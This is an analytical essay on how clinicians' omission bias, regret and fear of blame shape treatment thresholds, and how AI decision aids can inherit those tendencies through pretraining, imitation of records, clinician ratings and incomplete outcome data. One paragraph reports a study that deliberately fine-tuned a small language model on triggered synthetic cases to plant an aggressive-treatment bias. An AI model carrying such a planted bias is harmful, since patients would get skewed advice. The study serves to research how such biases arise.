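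Part of this restraint was reasonable. Some cardiologists avoided drugs that protect the heart but may damage the kidneys, because general practitioners had too few appointments to check patients' kidney function afterwards. A drug is more dangerous if nobody monitors the patient, so the shortage of appointments raises both H and the threshold. Surgeons likewise took on riskier patients in hospitals with respected kidney and intensive care departments, which could treat complications.

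But clinicians also said that involving colleagues spread the psychological burden of a bad outcome and the fear of being sued. Sharing the blame doesn't make a procedure safer, so if a doctor would treat a patient only with the backing of a colleague who adds no information or skill, the decision depends on something other than the patient's risk. The interviews can't show how often this happens, since they rely on what clinicians remember and are willing to admit.

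Omission bias may have little to do with physicians' apparent restraint in treating tuberculosis. Sreeramareddy and colleagues cite a study in Rwanda in which physicians wanted a 52.5 percent chance of tuberculosis before treating patients with negative sputum tests, while published data implied a threshold of 2.8 percent. Omission bias alone would explain the gap only if physicians counted harm from treatment about 38 times as heavily as harm from withholding it, which is hard to believe. Several national guidelines recommend laboratory confirmation before treatment, so some physicians may have been following them.

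The South Asian physicians had an implied threshold of 25 percent. Mistaken beliefs about risk don't explain it, because Sreeramareddy and colleagues calculated a threshold of 2.9 percent from the physicians' own estimates of death and illness. The physicians also didn't seem to mind causing a death more than allowing one. With a natural death scored as 1, their median regret was 4 for a death from failing to treat and 3 for a death from treating someone who didn't have the disease. That is the reverse of omission bias, so the ten-point scale probably accounts for much of the 25 percent.

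Doctors seem most willing to act when a patient is in immediate danger. *Confronting Patients' Refusal to Undergo Treatment* reports a survey of 393 Lithuanian physicians about cases in which a patient refused treatment. In two cases involving acute or urgent conditions, 64 and 73 percent said they would treat the patient anyway. Fewer said so in the other cases. The survey asked about consent and did not test for action bias, but it shows how strongly doctors can favor treatment.

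Earlier treatment can add to the pressure to intervene. *Clinician Perspectives on the Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Decision-Making Process* reports interviews about a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. One clinician described pressure to put patients on it when several specialists "have already done so much and things deteriorate".

Doctors also act readily when the treatment seems harmless and the disease seems dangerous. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* describes a trainee doctor who treats a patient for a kidney infection instead of a simpler urinary infection, to avoid missing something serious. Like the cardiologist who withholds a drug, he is trying to avoid harm, but the harm he fears comes from the disease. Doctors may use ear tubes and X-rays for the same reason.

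No study has compared all these decisions in the same doctors, so the pattern is a reasonable guess. The British interviews come closest to doing so. In them, clinicians who worried about damaging a patient's kidneys could hardly imagine withholding an invasive procedure in a life-threatening heart attack, however bad the kidneys were. Individual clinicians also seemed to differ more than specialties did, so even a separate correction for each specialty would fit many doctors badly.

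An aid that halved the harm weight everywhere would do the most damage where doctors already lean toward treating. If their treatment threshold is 0.11 instead of 0.20, the aid would lower it to 0.06 and recommend treating patients whom even these doctors would leave untreated.

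## How regret and relationships change physicians' choices

Doctors hold back from some treatments and rush into others, possibly because they try to avoid the mistake they would regret most. Suppose a patient has a 25 percent chance of a disease, and the treatment has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 2, as in the earlier examples. The threshold for treatment is 20 percent, so her doctor should treat her. But the same treatment badly hurt another of his patients last month, so he decides to wait.

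The doctor may now overestimate how often the treatment does harm. He may have the same estimates as before but be less willing to accept the harm, like a doctor with a harm weight of 2, whose threshold is 33 percent. Or he may still think the patient should have the treatment but fear being blamed if it goes wrong. She goes untreated in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Accurate figures would help a doctor who overestimates the harm. Asking the patient how she weighs the harms would help a doctor who gives them more weight than she does, but neither remedy will do much for a doctor who fears blame.

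### The regret threshold

In the standard theory of choice, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, dropped this assumption in 1982. In their regret theory, which *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* applies to medicine, people also compare what they got with what they would have got from the option they turned down. They feel regret if the other option would have been better and rejoice if it would have been worse, and they take these feelings into account when they choose. In 1985 the physician Alvan Feinstein similarly proposed that doctors avoid whichever action would cause them the most regret. He called this the "chagrin factor".

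Djulbegovic, Tsalatsanis and their colleagues turned this idea into a treatment threshold. Let Rm be the regret a doctor expects to feel if he misses a disease, and Rt the regret he expects to feel if he treats someone who doesn't have it. If the probability of disease is p, withholding treatment brings an expected regret of p × Rm, and treating brings (1 − p) × Rt. A doctor who wants to minimize his regret treats when

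pRm > (1 − p)Rt

and his threshold is

p* = Rt / (Rt + Rm)

If Rt is 1 and Rm is 9, the threshold is 10 percent, and he treats anyone whose chance of disease is higher than that. If he instead dreads needless treatment, with Rt at 9 and Rm at 1, the threshold is 90 percent, and he withholds treatment from people who are very probably ill. Regret can therefore cause either overtreatment or undertreatment.

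It can also do no damage at all. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, define regret as the difference between the value of the outcome that happened and the value of the one that the better choice would have brought. By that definition, Rm equals B and Rt equals H, and the regret threshold is the same as the ordinary one. A doctor whose regrets are proportional to his patients' losses will make the same choices as the formula. Regret distorts his decisions only if the proportions differ, and the harm weight measures by how much:

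w = (Rt/Rm) × (B/H)

With B = 8 and H = 2, the doctor who dreads missing a disease has a harm weight of 0.44, and the one who dreads needless treatment has a weight of 36. The first doctor wrongly treats patients whose chance of disease is between 10 and 20 percent, and 1,000 patients spread evenly over that range lose 500 units in total. The second wrongly withholds treatment between 20 and 90 percent, where 1,000 patients lose 3,500 units. Dread of needless treatment does more damage in this example because the treatment's benefit is large relative to its harm. For a toxic drug with little benefit, a threshold of 90 percent might be right.

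To find a doctor's threshold, Tsalatsanis and colleagues ask him to rate from 0 to 100 how much he would regret failing to provide a necessary treatment, and how much he would regret providing an unnecessary one. If he answers 60 and 30, his threshold is 30/90, or 33 percent. They suggest comparing this number with a prediction model's estimate of the patient's risk. The method is much quicker than a standard gamble, but it uses the doctor's feelings when it could use the patient's values. Tsalatsanis and colleagues acknowledge that patients feel regret too, so a decision aid could ask the patient the same two questions.

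Limited evidence suggests that the ratings predict what doctors do. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practicing physicians, three cases of a possible clot in the lung and three of leukemia that might return. The cases varied in how much good and harm treatment would do. Before the first case of each disease, the instructions gave the probability above which the standard formula favors treatment.

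The standard formula favored treatment in all six cases, but the doctors often withheld treatment. In the clot case with the least favorable balance of benefit and harm, the patient had a 50 percent chance of a clot, and 25 of 41 participants chose not to treat. Their median regret ratings in that case implied a treatment threshold of just over 50 percent. This regret threshold matched 31 of the 41 decisions, and the standard threshold matched 16. But in the leukemia case where treatment looked best, the standard threshold matched 36 decisions and the regret threshold only 23. Over all six cases, the regret threshold did slightly better than the standard one (p = 0.06), and a model that combined the two did best.

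These findings come from a small number of doctors deciding written cases. The doctors also rated their regret about the same cases, so some may have chosen first and then given ratings to match their choices.

In tuberculosis, physicians' beliefs about risk seem to matter more than their regret. The South Asian physicians' own estimates of risk implied a threshold of 2.9 percent instead of 5.9 percent, and when Sreeramareddy and colleagues added the physicians' regret, the threshold fell only to 2.0 percent. An aid that gave these doctors correct figures would change their threshold more than an aid that removed their regret, at least if they decided by calculation.

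Doctors also differ in how prone they are to regret. In *Thinking Styles and Regret in Physicians*, Djulbegovic, Beckstead and colleagues (2015) surveyed 221 physicians and found much more regret among those who have trouble choosing between many options, and somewhat less among those who rely on data. The survey didn't measure treatment decisions, but if regret influences them, a patient's care may depend partly on her doctor's temperament.

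### After a patient bleeds or dies

A better test is whether doctors change what they do after something goes wrong. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used Ontario health records to find doctors with a patient who had a major bleed while taking warfarin. For 530 of these doctors, it compared the last other patient with atrial fibrillation treated in the 90 days before the bleed with the first one treated in the 90 days after it. It did the same for 704 doctors with a patient who had a stroke while not taking warfarin, and repeated both comparisons for later periods. The table shows how the odds of prescribing warfarin changed, with 1 meaning no change.

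| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 91–180 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 181–270 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 271–360 | 0.72 | 1.23 |

Before the bleed, about 48 percent of patients got warfarin. The odds ratio of 0.60 means that about 36 percent did three to six months later. More than 90 percent of the patients in the main comparison were at high risk of stroke, so most had a good reason to take the drug. At the stroke risk used in the Nova Scotia interviews, 12 fewer patients on warfarin would mean about one more stroke over two years.

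None of the changes after a stroke was statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only increases of 30 percent or more in the odds, so the odds ratios of 1.22 and 1.23 may reflect a real but modest effect. Still, the contrast in the second period is hard to attribute to chance. Doctors' prescribing of ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart and blood pressure drugs, did not change after either event, so they hadn't become warier of prescribing in general.

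Choudhry and colleagues suggest two reasons why a bleed might matter more to doctors than a stroke. One is Feinstein's chagrin factor, which would explain the difference if doctors regret harm they caused more than harm they failed to prevent. The other is that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily recall an example, and a bleed that puts a patient in the hospital is memorable.

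A single bleed should barely change a doctor's estimate of the bleeding risk. If 20 of 1,000 patients bled in the trial he relies on, one more bleed raises his estimate from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. If he should learn from the bleed, he should also learn from the stroke, which is just as memorable. Doctors may not have connected the stroke with their own decision. Yusuke Nakamura, in a note to a Japanese government committee on compensation for the side effects of cancer drugs, took the study to mean that doctors blamed such strokes on the disease and didn't feel responsible. That is plausible, but prescription records can't confirm it or rule out fear of a lawsuit as the explanation.

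The effect may be larger than the table shows. Choudhry and colleagues inferred each patient's main doctor from billing records, and some of those doctors may not have known about the bleed when they saw their next patient. Such delays might also explain why prescribing fell further after the first three months. However, doctors with a patient who bled on warfarin tended to be the ones who prescribed it most, so the result may not apply to doctors who were already reluctant.

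An experiment with simulated patients found the opposite pattern. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that may burst. Surgery can prevent this, but some patients die from the operation, so doctors usually watch a small aneurysm until it grows. In *The Effects of Computer Simulated Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Outcomes on Physician Decisions*, Hemmerich, Elstein and colleagues (2009) recruited 63 surgeons and 69 geriatricians at conferences. They randomly gave each doctor a practice patient whose aneurysm burst during the wait, who died around the time of surgery, or whose operation succeeded. The doctors then decided when to operate on a second patient.

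Doctors who had seen the aneurysm burst chose surgery for the next patient at 1.87 times the rate of the others. A death from surgery made no significant difference to that choice. This is the opposite of the pattern in Ontario, where doctors reacted to harm from treatment but apparently not to harm from withholding it.

The experiment also separates the possible causes better. The simulation showed every doctor the current risks of rupture and surgery, the first patient's death gave no information about the second patient, and nobody could sue over a simulated death. The most likely cause is therefore a change in doctors' willingness to accept the risk of waiting, though some may have distrusted the figures. *Risk as feelings in the effect of patient outcomes* (Hemmerich, Elstein and colleagues, 2012) attributes the effect to anxiety and regret. The evidence that the rupture increased anxiety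 came from a separate group of 76 university students. The title refers to the distinction between quick emotional reactions to danger and deliberate analysis of it, which is described in *Affect, risk, and decision making*.

The doctors leaned toward surgery even without a recent death. In a related report, *Effect of Specialty and Recent Experience on Perioperative Decision-Making* (2012), 67 percent of geriatricians, 74 percent of anesthesiologists and 77 percent of surgeons went against the guidelines by operating while the risk of rupture was still lower than the risk of dying from surgery. The guideline is debatable, since a patient who waits will face the risk of rupture again later, but that can't explain why surgeons operated even earlier after a randomly assigned rupture. The rupture had less effect on geriatricians and no detectable effect on anesthesiologists.

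The warfarin and aneurysm results may differ because the doctors felt responsible for different things. A doctor who monitors an aneurysm has an explicit plan to wait, and if it bursts, the plan has failed. A patient may not be taking warfarin for many reasons, and her doctor may never have thought of that as his plan. If so, whether a doctor regrets an omission depends on whether he noticed making it. An aid that prompted doctors to record a decision not to prescribe might make them regret strokes more, though none of these studies tested that.

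### Fear of harm and fear of blame

When emergency clinicians decide whether to admit a patient or send her home, the cautious choice is usually to act by admitting her. *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* (Smulowitz, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) linked questionnaires from 889 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts to 421,301 visits by Medicare patients. The questionnaires measured willingness to take risks, stress from uncertainty, fear of malpractice suits and the need for a definite answer. Clinicians who tolerated less risk admitted more patients, especially for conditions that often lead to admission.

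The same group had found much weaker links between clinicians' attitudes and admissions in a different population. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024) studied 392,676 visits to 691 clinicians, mostly by patients with Medicaid or commercial insurance. Clinicians who were more willing to take risks in general tended to admit fewer patients, but the correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation between clinicians. Fear of malpractice had no detectable link with admissions. The Medicare patients were older, averaging almost 73, and perhaps more of them were borderline cases, where a clinician's attitude can affect the decision.

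Both studies are observational. The group sent out the questionnaires in 2020, after most or all of the visits, so clinicians' experience with patients may have shaped their attitudes to risk, as well as the reverse. Neither study measured how likely clinicians thought a particular patient was to get worse. A nervous clinician may admit more patients because he overestimates the danger or because he is less willing to accept it.

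Other research on caution also conflicts. *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty* describes the findings on uncertainty and the use of health services as mixed. *Influence of emotions on clinical performance in acute care* reviews a study by Katz and colleagues in which physicians who were more afraid of malpractice suits admitted more patients with suspected heart trouble and ordered more tests. This is defensive medicine, care that doctors provide to protect themselves from accusations. The review also covers a study in which fear of missing a bacterial infection led to unnecessary antibiotics. The doctors may have feared for the patient, their own reputation, or both.

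Emergency clinicians report more fear of harming a patient than of being sued. In *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm* (Ostrovsky, Novack and colleagues, 2022), 1,122 clinicians rated their fear of making a mistake that would harm a patient and their fear of making one that would get them sued, each on a scale from 1 to 6. The averages were 4.40 and 3.40, though clinicians may find it easier to admit to the first fear. Those who reported more of one fear also tended to report more of the other (a correlation of 0.53), and more experienced clinicians reported less of both, so removing the threat of lawsuits might leave much of their caution in place.

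In the focus groups of *Risks to the clinician of risk management*, clinicians worried that others would scrutinize their decisions, but they also described questioning themselves afterwards. One spoke of going home with the risk and being unable to "sleep for the next 3 or 4 nights". Legal protection would help with the scrutiny but wouldn't stop clinicians from blaming themselves.

Doctors have reason to expect blame even when they decide well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which repeats an experiment by Baron and Hershey, describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. After allowing for those deaths, the operation adds nearly four years of life on average. Participants rated the same decision to operate differently depending on whether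 they read that the operation had succeeded or failed.

Fear of blame can push doctors toward acting or not acting, depending on what people blame them for. The makers of the Sabin vaccine were sued for causing polio. In emergency medicine, the usual complaint may instead be that doctors did too little, and fear of that complaint leads them to order more tests. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, found widespread fear of malpractice claims. It cites an earlier Turkish study of negligent homicide claims involving emergency departments, in which the most common allegation was failure to evaluate the patient adequately.

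The extra caution seems to bring patients little benefit. *Impact of Emergency Clinician Admit Tendencies for Chest Pain on Downstream Care* (2026) compared clinicians who admitted many patients with chest pain to colleagues in the same emergency departments who admitted few, across 223,645 visits. The high admitters' patients had 21 percent more heart tests within a week and 14 percent more procedures on their coronary arteries within a month, and their care cost 11 percent more. But they were about as likely as the other patients to be admitted with a heart attack over the next six months.

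A small benefit is still possible, since the data are consistent with up to 17 percent fewer heart attacks and don't include deaths. But UCLA Health's *Emergency department physicians vary widely in their likelihood of hospitalizing a patient* reports that patients of high-admitting physicians were no less likely to die and more likely to go home within 24 hours. If high admitters were better at spotting danger, their patients should have done better. Neither study measured fear, so some of these clinicians may admit patients out of habit rather than fear.

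### Choosing for oneself and for a patient

Doctors don't suffer the side effects of the treatments they recommend, but they may have to answer for a patient's death. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, tested whether this changes doctors' choices. They surveyed two representative samples of American primary care physicians. Each physician read about two treatments for a dangerous illness, one of which gave a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned physicians either to imagine being the patient or to advise one.

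The blog Healthcare Economist reports that in a colon cancer case, 37.8 percent of physicians chose the treatment with the higher death rate for themselves, but only 24.5 percent recommended it to a patient. In an avian flu case, the figures were 62.9 and 48.5 percent.

Both groups read the same numbers, so they probably judged the likelihood of each outcome similarly. Physicians gave survival more weight when they advised someone else. They may have been unable to imagine a stranger's side effects as vividly as their own, or may have found a death harder to defend than a side effect. The survey can't distinguish a changed willingness to accept risk from fear of blame, but a version in which the advice was permanently anonymous might.

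It also can't show which choice was better. A patient who asks "What would you do?" may get a different answer from one who asks "What should I do?", and the doctor doesn't learn from either answer how the patient feels about the side effects.

An earlier experiment by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found a similar difference among people who only imagined being physicians. According to Scientific American's *Which Flu Risk Would You Take?*, 2,400 people answered online in the role of a patient, a parent deciding for their child, a doctor giving advice, or a medical director writing rules for many patients. They imagined a flu with a 10 percent chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5 percent chance of doing so. People in each of the other three roles were more likely to choose the vaccine than those deciding for themselves as patients, and answers to a question about chemotherapy followed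 a similar trend.

Omission bias was strongest among people choosing for themselves. This counts somewhat against the idea that the bias comes mainly from fear of blame, because someone choosing for another person might be expected to worry more about causing a death. The result also means that an aid might pick up more omission bias by asking patients to choose a treatment than by asking their doctors, which is a further reason to ask about outcomes and causes separately. But the participants had no medical training, no patient in front of them and no medical license at risk, so the result is weak evidence about real physicians.

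### Knowing the patient

The experiments on advising patients involve strangers, so they don't show whether a doctor estimates risk differently for someone he knows or likes. A recent trial could help answer that question. Syfrah (2025), a listing of clinical trials, describes a study by Joseph Reiff and Aneesh Rai of the University of Maryland, who aim to enroll 300 emergency physicians, cardiologists and hospital internists. Each physician rates eight patients with chest pain. Half see only the medical facts and the patient's race and gender, and the other half also see personal details such as a nickname or hobbies.

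The physicians estimate each patient's chance of a major heart problem in the next six weeks, from 0 to 100 percent, and choose a diagnostic test. Reiff and Rai compare their estimates with the HEART score, a tested formula that puts the low-risk patients at about 1.3 percent and the medium-risk patients at about 14.3 percent. The study finished in September 2025, but the entry, last updated in January 2026, gives no results.

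The design is good because it measures the risk estimate and the decision to test separately. If a nickname changes both, the physician has probably misjudged the risk, since a nickname is not evidence about the heart. If it changes only the decision, he is treating the same risk differently because the patient has become a person to him. The trial is less suited to studying the effects of twenty years of acquaintance, because a few lines about hobbies create no loyalty, and physicians who know a patient well also know medically useful things about her.

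Patients with a long relationship with their doctor seem to have better results, however that relationship affects the doctor's judgment. *Which is the best for the warfarin monitoring* compared 156 patients who saw the same physician for warfarin checks with 469 who saw various physicians. Major bleeds affected 9.0 percent of the first group and 16.2 percent of the second, and clots reached the brain in 3.8 and 13.4 percent, respectively.

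Patients who kept the same physician had fewer bleeds and fewer strokes. If physicians had only become more cautious about bleeding as they got to know their patients, they would have prescribed less warfarin, and the patients would have had fewer bleeds but more strokes. The drop in both suggests better control of the dose, perhaps because the physicians knew their patients' history or because the patients understood their treatment better. Patients who keep the same physician may also be more organized or healthier to begin with, so the physician may explain only part of the difference.

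Families can affect a decision in all of these ways at once. Suppose the 78-year-old woman's daughter comes to the appointment. She may tell the doctor that her mother has fallen twice since spring, which should raise his estimate of the risk of a bleed. She may say that her mother has always dreaded a stroke, which is a reason to accept more bleeding risk if her mother agrees. Or she may warn him that she will hold him responsible if anything happens, which has no bearing on what her mother needs. An aid should take account of the falls and, once the woman has confirmed it, the dread of a stroke. It should ignore the warning, though that will be harder for the doctor.

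## How an AI system can learn these tendencies from clinicians

A daughter's threat can't frighten an AI system, but developers may train the system on thousands of decisions by doctors who were frightened by such threats. The system can learn doctors' tendencies from pretraining text, records of what doctors did, clinicians' ratings of its answers, and outcome data with gaps that doctors' choices created.

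No study seems to have traced omission bias from physicians into a trained system by any of these routes. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for omission bias but did not examine how it arises in training. The closest medical demonstration, *How to train your model organism* (2026), involved a different bias. Researchers deliberately trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 synthetic cases with the feature meant to trigger the bias and 500 without it. A modest number of examples can therefore teach a model a treatment bias, but the researchers wrote these examples to show the bias, and hospital records may show one much less clearly.

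### Text

If 60 of 100 pretraining passages about a certain kind of patient recommend waiting, the model's best prediction is that a similar passage has a 60 percent chance of recommending it, regardless of the writers' reasons.

Dentella and colleagues call cognitive biases "pervasive in language" and think these biases are harder to correct than social ones. Developers can reduce a social bias by balancing the examples in a data set, but to balance text about blood thinners, they would first have to decide how often doctors should prescribe the drugs.

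Pretraining on medical text could produce either an omission bias or an action bias, and it isn't obvious which. Textbooks repeat "first, do no harm", and people probably write more about a bleed that ends in a lawsuit than about a stroke that nobody prevented. But case reports mostly describe things that doctors did, which could teach a model to favor action.

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* offers preliminary evidence that a human-like bias in choices can appear without any fine-tuning or human feedback. The bias is a preference for options that did well relative to their alternatives, sometimes over options with a higher absolute payoff. This makes it more plausible that models learn omission bias during pretraining, but doesn't establish it.

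### Records of what doctors did

Suppose doctors with a harm weight of 2 treat every patient whose probability of disease is above 33 percent and nobody below it. A system that imitates these doctors makes the fewest errors by predicting no treatment for patients with a probability of 25 percent, since none of them were treated, and treatment for patients with a probability of 40 percent, since all of them were. With enough records, its predictions will switch from no treatment to treatment at about 33 percent.

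Testing the system on new records from the same doctors won't reveal a problem, because the system will predict their decisions almost perfectly. Collecting more records will only make its estimate of the doctors' threshold more precise.

Real doctors disagree, so the result depends on how the developer uses the predictions. Suppose 60 percent of doctors have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 1. Patients with a risk between 20 and 33 percent then get treatment 40 percent of the time, and an accurate system will predict that. If the software recommends whatever most doctors would do, it will advise against treatment for all of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 such patients, the doctors' decisions would lead to a loss of 400 units, and the software's advice to a loss of 667.

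If only 40 percent of doctors are cautious, the same rule recommends treatment for everyone in that range, and the loss falls from 267 units to zero. Imitating the majority can therefore remove a bias that only a minority of doctors have, but it worsens a bias that most of them share.

Records also include patients who went untreated for other reasons, such as their own refusal. Unless the record gives the reason, these patients look like those whose doctors decided against treatment. A system that imitates these records may advise against treatment for a woman who would have accepted it, because another woman refused.

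The system would mostly learn the average effect of doctors' regret on their prescribing. In Ontario, doctors' warfarin prescribing fell from about 48 to about 36 percent of patients some months after one of their patients had a bleed. Another patient's chart doesn't normally mention that bleed, so the system can't learn when doctors react this way. If a fifth of its records came from such months, it would learn a rate of about 46 percent. A few doctors' temporary reaction would then make the system slightly and permanently more cautious with all patients.

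Relational factors work similarly when the record omits them. If the record includes a relational factor, such as how long the doctor has known the patient, the system can learn to advise long-standing patients differently. Nobody would know whether the doctors had used private knowledge of those patients or had been less willing to take risks with them.

### Ratings by clinicians

In learning from feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model toward high-scoring answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the standard assumption about how scores relate to raters' choices. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

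P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Raters choose each answer half the time when the scores are equal, and choose answer a 73 percent of the time when its score is one point higher.

Suppose clinicians compare "treat" with "wait" for a patient who has a 30 percent chance of disease, with B = 8 and H = 2 as before. Treatment is worth 2.4 − 1.4, or 1 unit. If waiting scores 0 and each unit of benefit equals one point of reward, 73 percent of unbiased raters would prefer to treat.

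Raters with a harm weight of 2 also subtract a penalty for harm caused by acting, which here is another 1.4. Treatment then scores 1 − 1.4, or −0.4, and only 40 percent of raters prefer it. The reward model works backward from their choices:

r(treat) − r(wait) = ln(0.40 / 0.60) ≈ −0.4

The learned reward therefore contains the penalty, and nothing in the ratings distinguishes it from a real medical disadvantage. If raters judge patients with many different probabilities, the score for treating is 8p − 4(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.33. This is the same threshold that the system would have learned from the doctors' records.

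Clinicians who rate a model's answers can also miss the problem. A clinician who reads one answer about one patient may find it sensible, but can't see that the model also advises doing nothing when the default is reversed. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two answers.

### How a 60:40 split becomes one answer

The 40 percent of raters who would have treated this patient may have almost no influence on the finished model. Xiao and colleagues point out that if 51 percent of raters prefer one answer, a model trained only to get the highest score will give that answer every time.

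Developers usually limit this by also penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. The strength of this penalty is β. For a choice between two answers, the best policy under the combined objective satisfies

odds of "wait" after training = odds before × exp((r(wait) − r(treat)) / β)

The table shows how often the model would advise waiting when 60 percent of raters prefer to wait.

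| Strength of the penalty (β) | If it advised waiting 50% of the time before | If it advised waiting 20% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 93% |

The model keeps much of its leaning from earlier training if the penalty is strong, but if the penalty is weak, it gives the raters' majority answer almost every time, even when that majority is slim. It reproduces the raters' split only if it starts neutral and β is 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse" and show that the distortion persists even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

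The proposed remedy rewards the model for varied answers. In tests on two small models, it reduced the gap between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 percent. A closer match is useful for questions of taste, but an exact match would be an odd goal for a decision aid. If the aid advised 60 of 100 identical patients to wait and the other 40 to accept treatment, the advice each patient got would depend on chance, as it does when it depends on which doctor they happen to see. It would be better to tell all 100 that doctors disagree and ask what they want.

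*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* found a pattern that looks like preference collapse. On 24 of its 50 clinical dilemmas, neither option got more than 70 percent of the 25 physicians' votes. Twelve language models each answered every dilemma ten times. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of cases, and its answers were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians. But learning from feedback may not be the cause. Each physician answered only once, so a single physician asked ten times might have been just as consistent.

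### Learning from outcomes

Developers can avoid copying doctors' decisions or opinions by training a system to predict what happens to patients, such as strokes and bleeds. The system then estimates probabilities, and someone has to choose openly how much weight to give each harm. This is an advantage, but doctors still influence which outcomes get into the data. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the "label" (the correct answer for a patient) exists only for patients whom doctors chose to test or treat.

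Suppose 250 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Doctors test the 200 who look sickest and find 80 cases. The other 170 cases go unrecorded.

- If developers count untested patients as healthy, the recorded rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8 percent. This is below the treatment threshold of 20 percent, so the software will advise against treating patients who should get treatment.
- If developers use only the tested patients, the rate is 80 in 200, or 40 percent. The true rate among untested patients is about 21 percent, so the software will overestimate their risk.

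In the first case, doctors' reluctance to test has become a low estimate of risk. Setting the harm weight to 1 won't correct the estimate, because the error is in the probability. In the second case, the same reluctance could lead to overtreatment.

Treatment also distorts recorded outcomes, because it prevents some strokes. If half of the patients described in the Nova Scotia interviews took warfarin, the group's recorded stroke rate would be 8 percent, midway between 12 percent without the drug and 4 percent with it. For people who bleed easily, the average patient's threshold for taking warfarin was a 10 percent risk of stroke. A system that used the recorded rate as the untreated risk would advise these patients against warfarin, although their untreated risk is 12 percent.

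To reduce this problem, developers can choose outcomes that hospitals record for everyone, such as deaths or admissions for stroke, instead of test results. They can also use randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets treatment. Or they can compare similar patients who happened to see more and less cautious doctors, as the study of chest pain in emergency departments did. The comparison works only where doctors disagree. If no doctor treats patients with a 10 percent risk, the records can't show how those patients would do if treated.

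Another approach is to estimate the missing labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes a form of expectation-maximization, which fills gaps in the data with estimates, refits the model and repeats. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the assumptions about why doctors left some patients untested.

Training a system on outcomes is probably better than training it to imitate doctors when the data cover everyone and include all the outcomes that patients care about. A system that predicts strokes but not bleeds will make warfarin look better than it is, however complete its stroke data are. If the data are incomplete, a system trained on outcomes may be harder to correct than one that openly imitates doctors, because the doctors' habits are hidden in what looks like a neutral estimate of risk.

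### Why behavior alone can't separate bias from value

Suppose a developer finds that doctors at one hospital treat only when the probability of disease is above 33 percent, and wants to know whether to correct this. The doctors may have a harm weight of 2 and patients for whom the harm of needless treatment is 2. Or they may have no bias, but have patients who dread the side effects so much that the harm is 4. The threshold is 4/12 either way, so the doctors would make the same decision about every patient.

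The developer's choice matters a good deal. For 1,000 patients spread evenly between 20 and 33 percent, the losses are:

| | If the doctors are biased (H = 2) | If the patients dread the harm (H = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold at 33% | 667 units | 0 |
| Lower it to 20% | 0 | 800 units |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this result. They explain a person's behavior by what the person wants and how the person turns those wants into choices. For any set of wants, some way of choosing would produce the observed behavior. The doctors might even want their patients to do badly and consistently make choices that defeat that aim. More observations can't rule out such explanations, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict the behavior perfectly.

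Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't settle such questions either. Describing malicious doctors who always blunder takes hardly more information than describing kind doctors who mostly succeed. An even simpler explanation is that the doctors want nothing and just follow a rule.

Nobody takes these explanations seriously, because people share assumptions about what doctors want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and a developer has to supply them because they can't be inferred from behavior alone. These assumptions easily rule out the explanation that the doctors are malicious. They help much less with the hospital, because reasonable people disagree about whether doctors who fear side effects are biased or considerate.

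### What extra information helps

One useful assumption is that patients' own answers determine how bad the harm is. A threshold of 33 percent then implies a harm weight of 2 if patients at the hospital rate the harm at 2, and a weight of 1 if they rate it at 4.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a general framework for this kind of inference. The investigator fixes some quantities as the standard, then searches for values of the others that best reproduce the observed decisions. Jarrett and colleagues want to answer questions such as how aggressive a clinician seems, and they describe the answers as "as-if" interpretations of behavior, not facts about the clinician's thinking.

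The answer depends on whether the investigator fixes H or the harm weight, and either choice fits the records perfectly. The framework makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it.

Jarrett and colleagues also allow for mistaken beliefs. A doctor who thinks the harm is twice as likely as it is would have the same 33 percent threshold, so the threshold alone can't show how much of it comes from a mistaken belief and how much from the weight the doctor gives to harm. Separating the two requires asking doctors for their estimates, as Sreeramareddy and colleagues did with tuberculosis.

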